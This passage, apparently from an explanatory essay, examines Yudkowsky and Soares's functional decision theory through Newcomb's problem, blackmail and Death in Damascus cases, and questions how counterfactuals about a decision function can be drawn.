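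Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, which they call the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for arrows from a mathematical function, so Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given. They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They add that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions about how other people would predict her, which people already do fairly well.

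The comparison with mathematicians works best while the answer is unknown. Before Ruth has finished deliberating, she can ask how likely the box is to be full given each output, as a mathematician asks what is likely given an unproved conjecture. This requires only uncertainty, and some functional decision theorists hope to define their theory this way. But Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that shows why such conditioning is risky. An agent can take either $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is convinced that she always takes the $1 unless a ray strikes, then taking the $100 is evidence of a $900 loss, so she takes the $1. To avoid this, she has to ask what would happen if she took the $100, not what taking it would indicate. If the act is the output of a known function,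 that brings back the impossible question.

In a variant of the theory, Ruth instead considers what would happen if she used a different procedure, which is possible. But the predictor modelled the procedure she actually uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she would also have to imagine the predictor treating the old procedure as if it behaved like the new one, which is the same impossibility the variant was meant to avoid.

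### Choosing a graph by its results

If no fact settles how to draw the arrows from the new node, perhaps Ruth may draw them in whatever way leads to the best decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this view when they write that "utility has primacy". They argue that everyone should be pleased to learn that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory, because its followers get more of what they want, and that it would be strange to call another theory correct but hide its textbooks from her. Topper (2020) makes a similar case in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* by having the theory compete directly with its rivals in a simulation.

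Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Anyone can invent a problem that favours a bad theory, such as one where a predictor enriches people who always choose the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a way of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor rewards an act that followers of any theory could perform. They believe functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, but they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone punishes whoever acts the same way as a copy of a functional decision theorist. The punishment depends only on acts, yet a functional decision theorist always loses and other people may not.

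Comparing results also doesn't show who chose well. Ruth takes one box and leaves with $1 million, while Omar takes both and leaves with $1,000. Ruth is richer, but the people who abstain in the smoking table also have less cancer, and Yudkowsky and Soares still recommend smoking. To judge Ruth's choice, we need to know what she would have received if she had taken both boxes. A causal theorist says $1,001,000, and a functional theorist says probably $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point against the argument that taking both boxes always leaves you $1,000 better off. They argue that theories differ on how to work out what would have happened otherwise, so the argument only restates the causal theorist's view. A claim that Ruth's choice was the profitable one likewise depends on which theory is used to work out the alternative.

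They can avoid the circle by comparing ways of deciding instead of single choices. Suppose we toss a coin for each of a thousand people, before any predictions are made, and train half to take one box and half to take both. The one-boxers will become much richer than the two-boxers. If we use the coin to pick half of another thousand people and train them to smoke, the coin makes no difference to their health. Both results are causal, and a causal decision theorist would predict them. They give Ruth a good reason to become someone who takes one box, if she can do so early enough. They don't show what her closed box would have contained if her function had returned a different answer, because nobody in the experiment has a function that returns an answer that is impossible for it.

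Yudkowsky and Soares follow the policy even when it is sure to cost money. In another of their cases, a blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 and threatening to release information that would cost the victim $1 million. She sends it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, but there is a 0.09 per cent chance that she wrongly predicts payment from someone who would refuse. People who pay therefore lose $1,000 every time, while people who refuse lose $900 on average. A functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the letter, when refusing is certain to cost her $1 million. If the chance of error were above 0.1 per cent, she would pay. Her graph includes a world in which no letter came, although she knows that one did.

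### The same beliefs with different graphs

This doesn't mean that she has false beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the scenarios an agent uses to compare acts as "decision-theoretic instruments constructed from beliefs", like notes on scratch paper. They take no position on what a computation is, or whether it exists apart from the machines that perform it. But they say a good agent's scenarios should track the dependence she believes exists in the world, so she isn't free to draw whatever arrows would be profitable. She has to believe the predictor models her, and that belief can be false.

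Their example of what happens otherwise is a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death predicts perfectly where the man will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give him an even chance of surviving. He values survival at $1 million. He believes that he will certainly die without the coin, but as a causal decision theorist he treats Death's location as independent of his choice. If he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Death will be in Damascus, going to Aleppo seems to give him a 60 per cent chance of survival, better than the coin's 50. Whatever his credence, one of the two cities will seem at least as good as the coin, so he doesn't buy it, and he dies. This is a strong objection to scenarios that ignore what the agent believes. It gives less support to the new node, since an evidential decision theorist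 would also buy the coin.

Even this man has accurate credences, as a side bet would show. Suppose Ruth and Omar watch a stranger take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Ruth uses the graph with the extra node and Omar uses the ordinary causal one, but both think there is a 99 per cent chance that the box is full and would pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. They disagree only about what would have happened if the stranger had taken both boxes. By contrast, someone who adopts the leverage penalty as a prior would put a different price on a ticket that pays if the man in the alley is honest than someone who doesn't, so she can't defend the penalty as just an aid to calculation.
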